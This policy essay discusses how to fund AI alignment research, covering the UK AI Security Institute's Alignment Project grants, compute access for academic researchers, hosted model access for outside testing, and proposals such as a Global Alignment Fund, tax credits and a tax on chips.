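Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the largest programme described here for outside researchers. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The smallest grants in the first year were £50,000, and the institute also offers advice from its own researchers. Canada added C$1 million to the project through its own AI safety institute, according to the Government of Canada (2025). At the time, Canada's budget for compute refunds was C$300 million.

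By early 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The whole fund would pay for about eight hours of Anthropic's compute. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, as Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports.

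Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund. Their support helps to spread the cost, but OpenAI could treat its £5.6 million as a substitute for safety research it would otherwise have done itself. A researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses a backer. The government can limit that risk by choosing the projects itself and giving companies no say over publication.

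University researchers usually have too little compute of their own for a subsidy to displace much of it. In 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, advised a British government review of the country's computing needs. Its paper, *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), gave the example of BLOOM, a freely available language model. Just running BLOOM took more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and a suitable Nvidia system had a launch price of over $199,000.

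They were less sure that the government should provide compute rather than cash. Researchers may know better than officials whether they need chips, data or another colleague. But a national fund could negotiate lower prices, and some universities' purchasing rules make it hard to buy cloud services. They recommended asking how best to support academic research before deciding to provide compute.

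Heim and Anderljung worried mainly that outsiders could no longer examine powerful models, and wanted public money to fund research into how these models fail. In a separate submission to the same review, also called *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts went further and named safety and security researchers among those who should have priority for academic compute.

Free chips do not let a researcher examine a model that its developer keeps private. Heim and Anderljung suggested that a public compute fund should also host models behind an interface, so that researchers could test them without obtaining a copy. The operator could monitor use and block dangerous requests. Hosting the most advanced commercial models would need their developers' agreement, which a government could make a condition of giving them money. This condition is easier to verify than the purpose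 of a developer's own research, because outside researchers would know at once if they were denied access.

They also proposed stricter checks for larger allocations. A student who wants a few chips for a week might fill in a short form, while a group that wants thousands would have to explain how it will prevent misuse of its model. These checks matter even for safety research, since a project that begins as a study of dangerous behaviour can produce a more capable system.

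### Where the money could come from

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research and proposed a Global Alignment Fund to increase it. Fox estimated that the total would rise almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes contributed 1% of their public research budgets. Fox called the $400 million figure rough, and it is probably out of date. If Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety throughout the first half of 2026, that compute alone may have cost around $350 million, although the company's definition of safety may be broader than Fox's.

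Fox also mentioned tax credits for companies' own alignment research. A 20% credit for Anthropic would have cost about $70 million over those six months even if the company had changed nothing. The same money would pay for about 50 of the Alignment Project's largest grants.

Another possibility is a tax on chips. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones, in a 2025 paper about how much to spend on reducing AI risk, asks whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. A 1% tax on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $4.3 billion a year if sales stayed at their late-2026 rate.

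While chips are scarce, the sellers would pay most of such a tax, for the same reason they keep most of a broad subsidy. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 1, a 1% tax would raise the price developers pay by about 0.17%. Developers would pay a larger share once factories could expand. A tax on sales would also miss the chips Google makes for itself, so a government would do better to tax computing capacity, whoever designed the chip. If only one country taxed chips, companies would have a reason to build their data centres elsewhere.

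A tax would provide a steady income, but Goolsbee found that part of a rapid increase in research money can go into higher pay if the number of researchers cannot keep up. A fund that suddenly spent $4.3 billion a year, more than ten times Fox's estimate of total spending, could use much of it to hire people away from existing safety teams. Starting the tax at a tenth of a percent would still raise about $430 million a year, and the government could increase the rate as universities trained more researchers.
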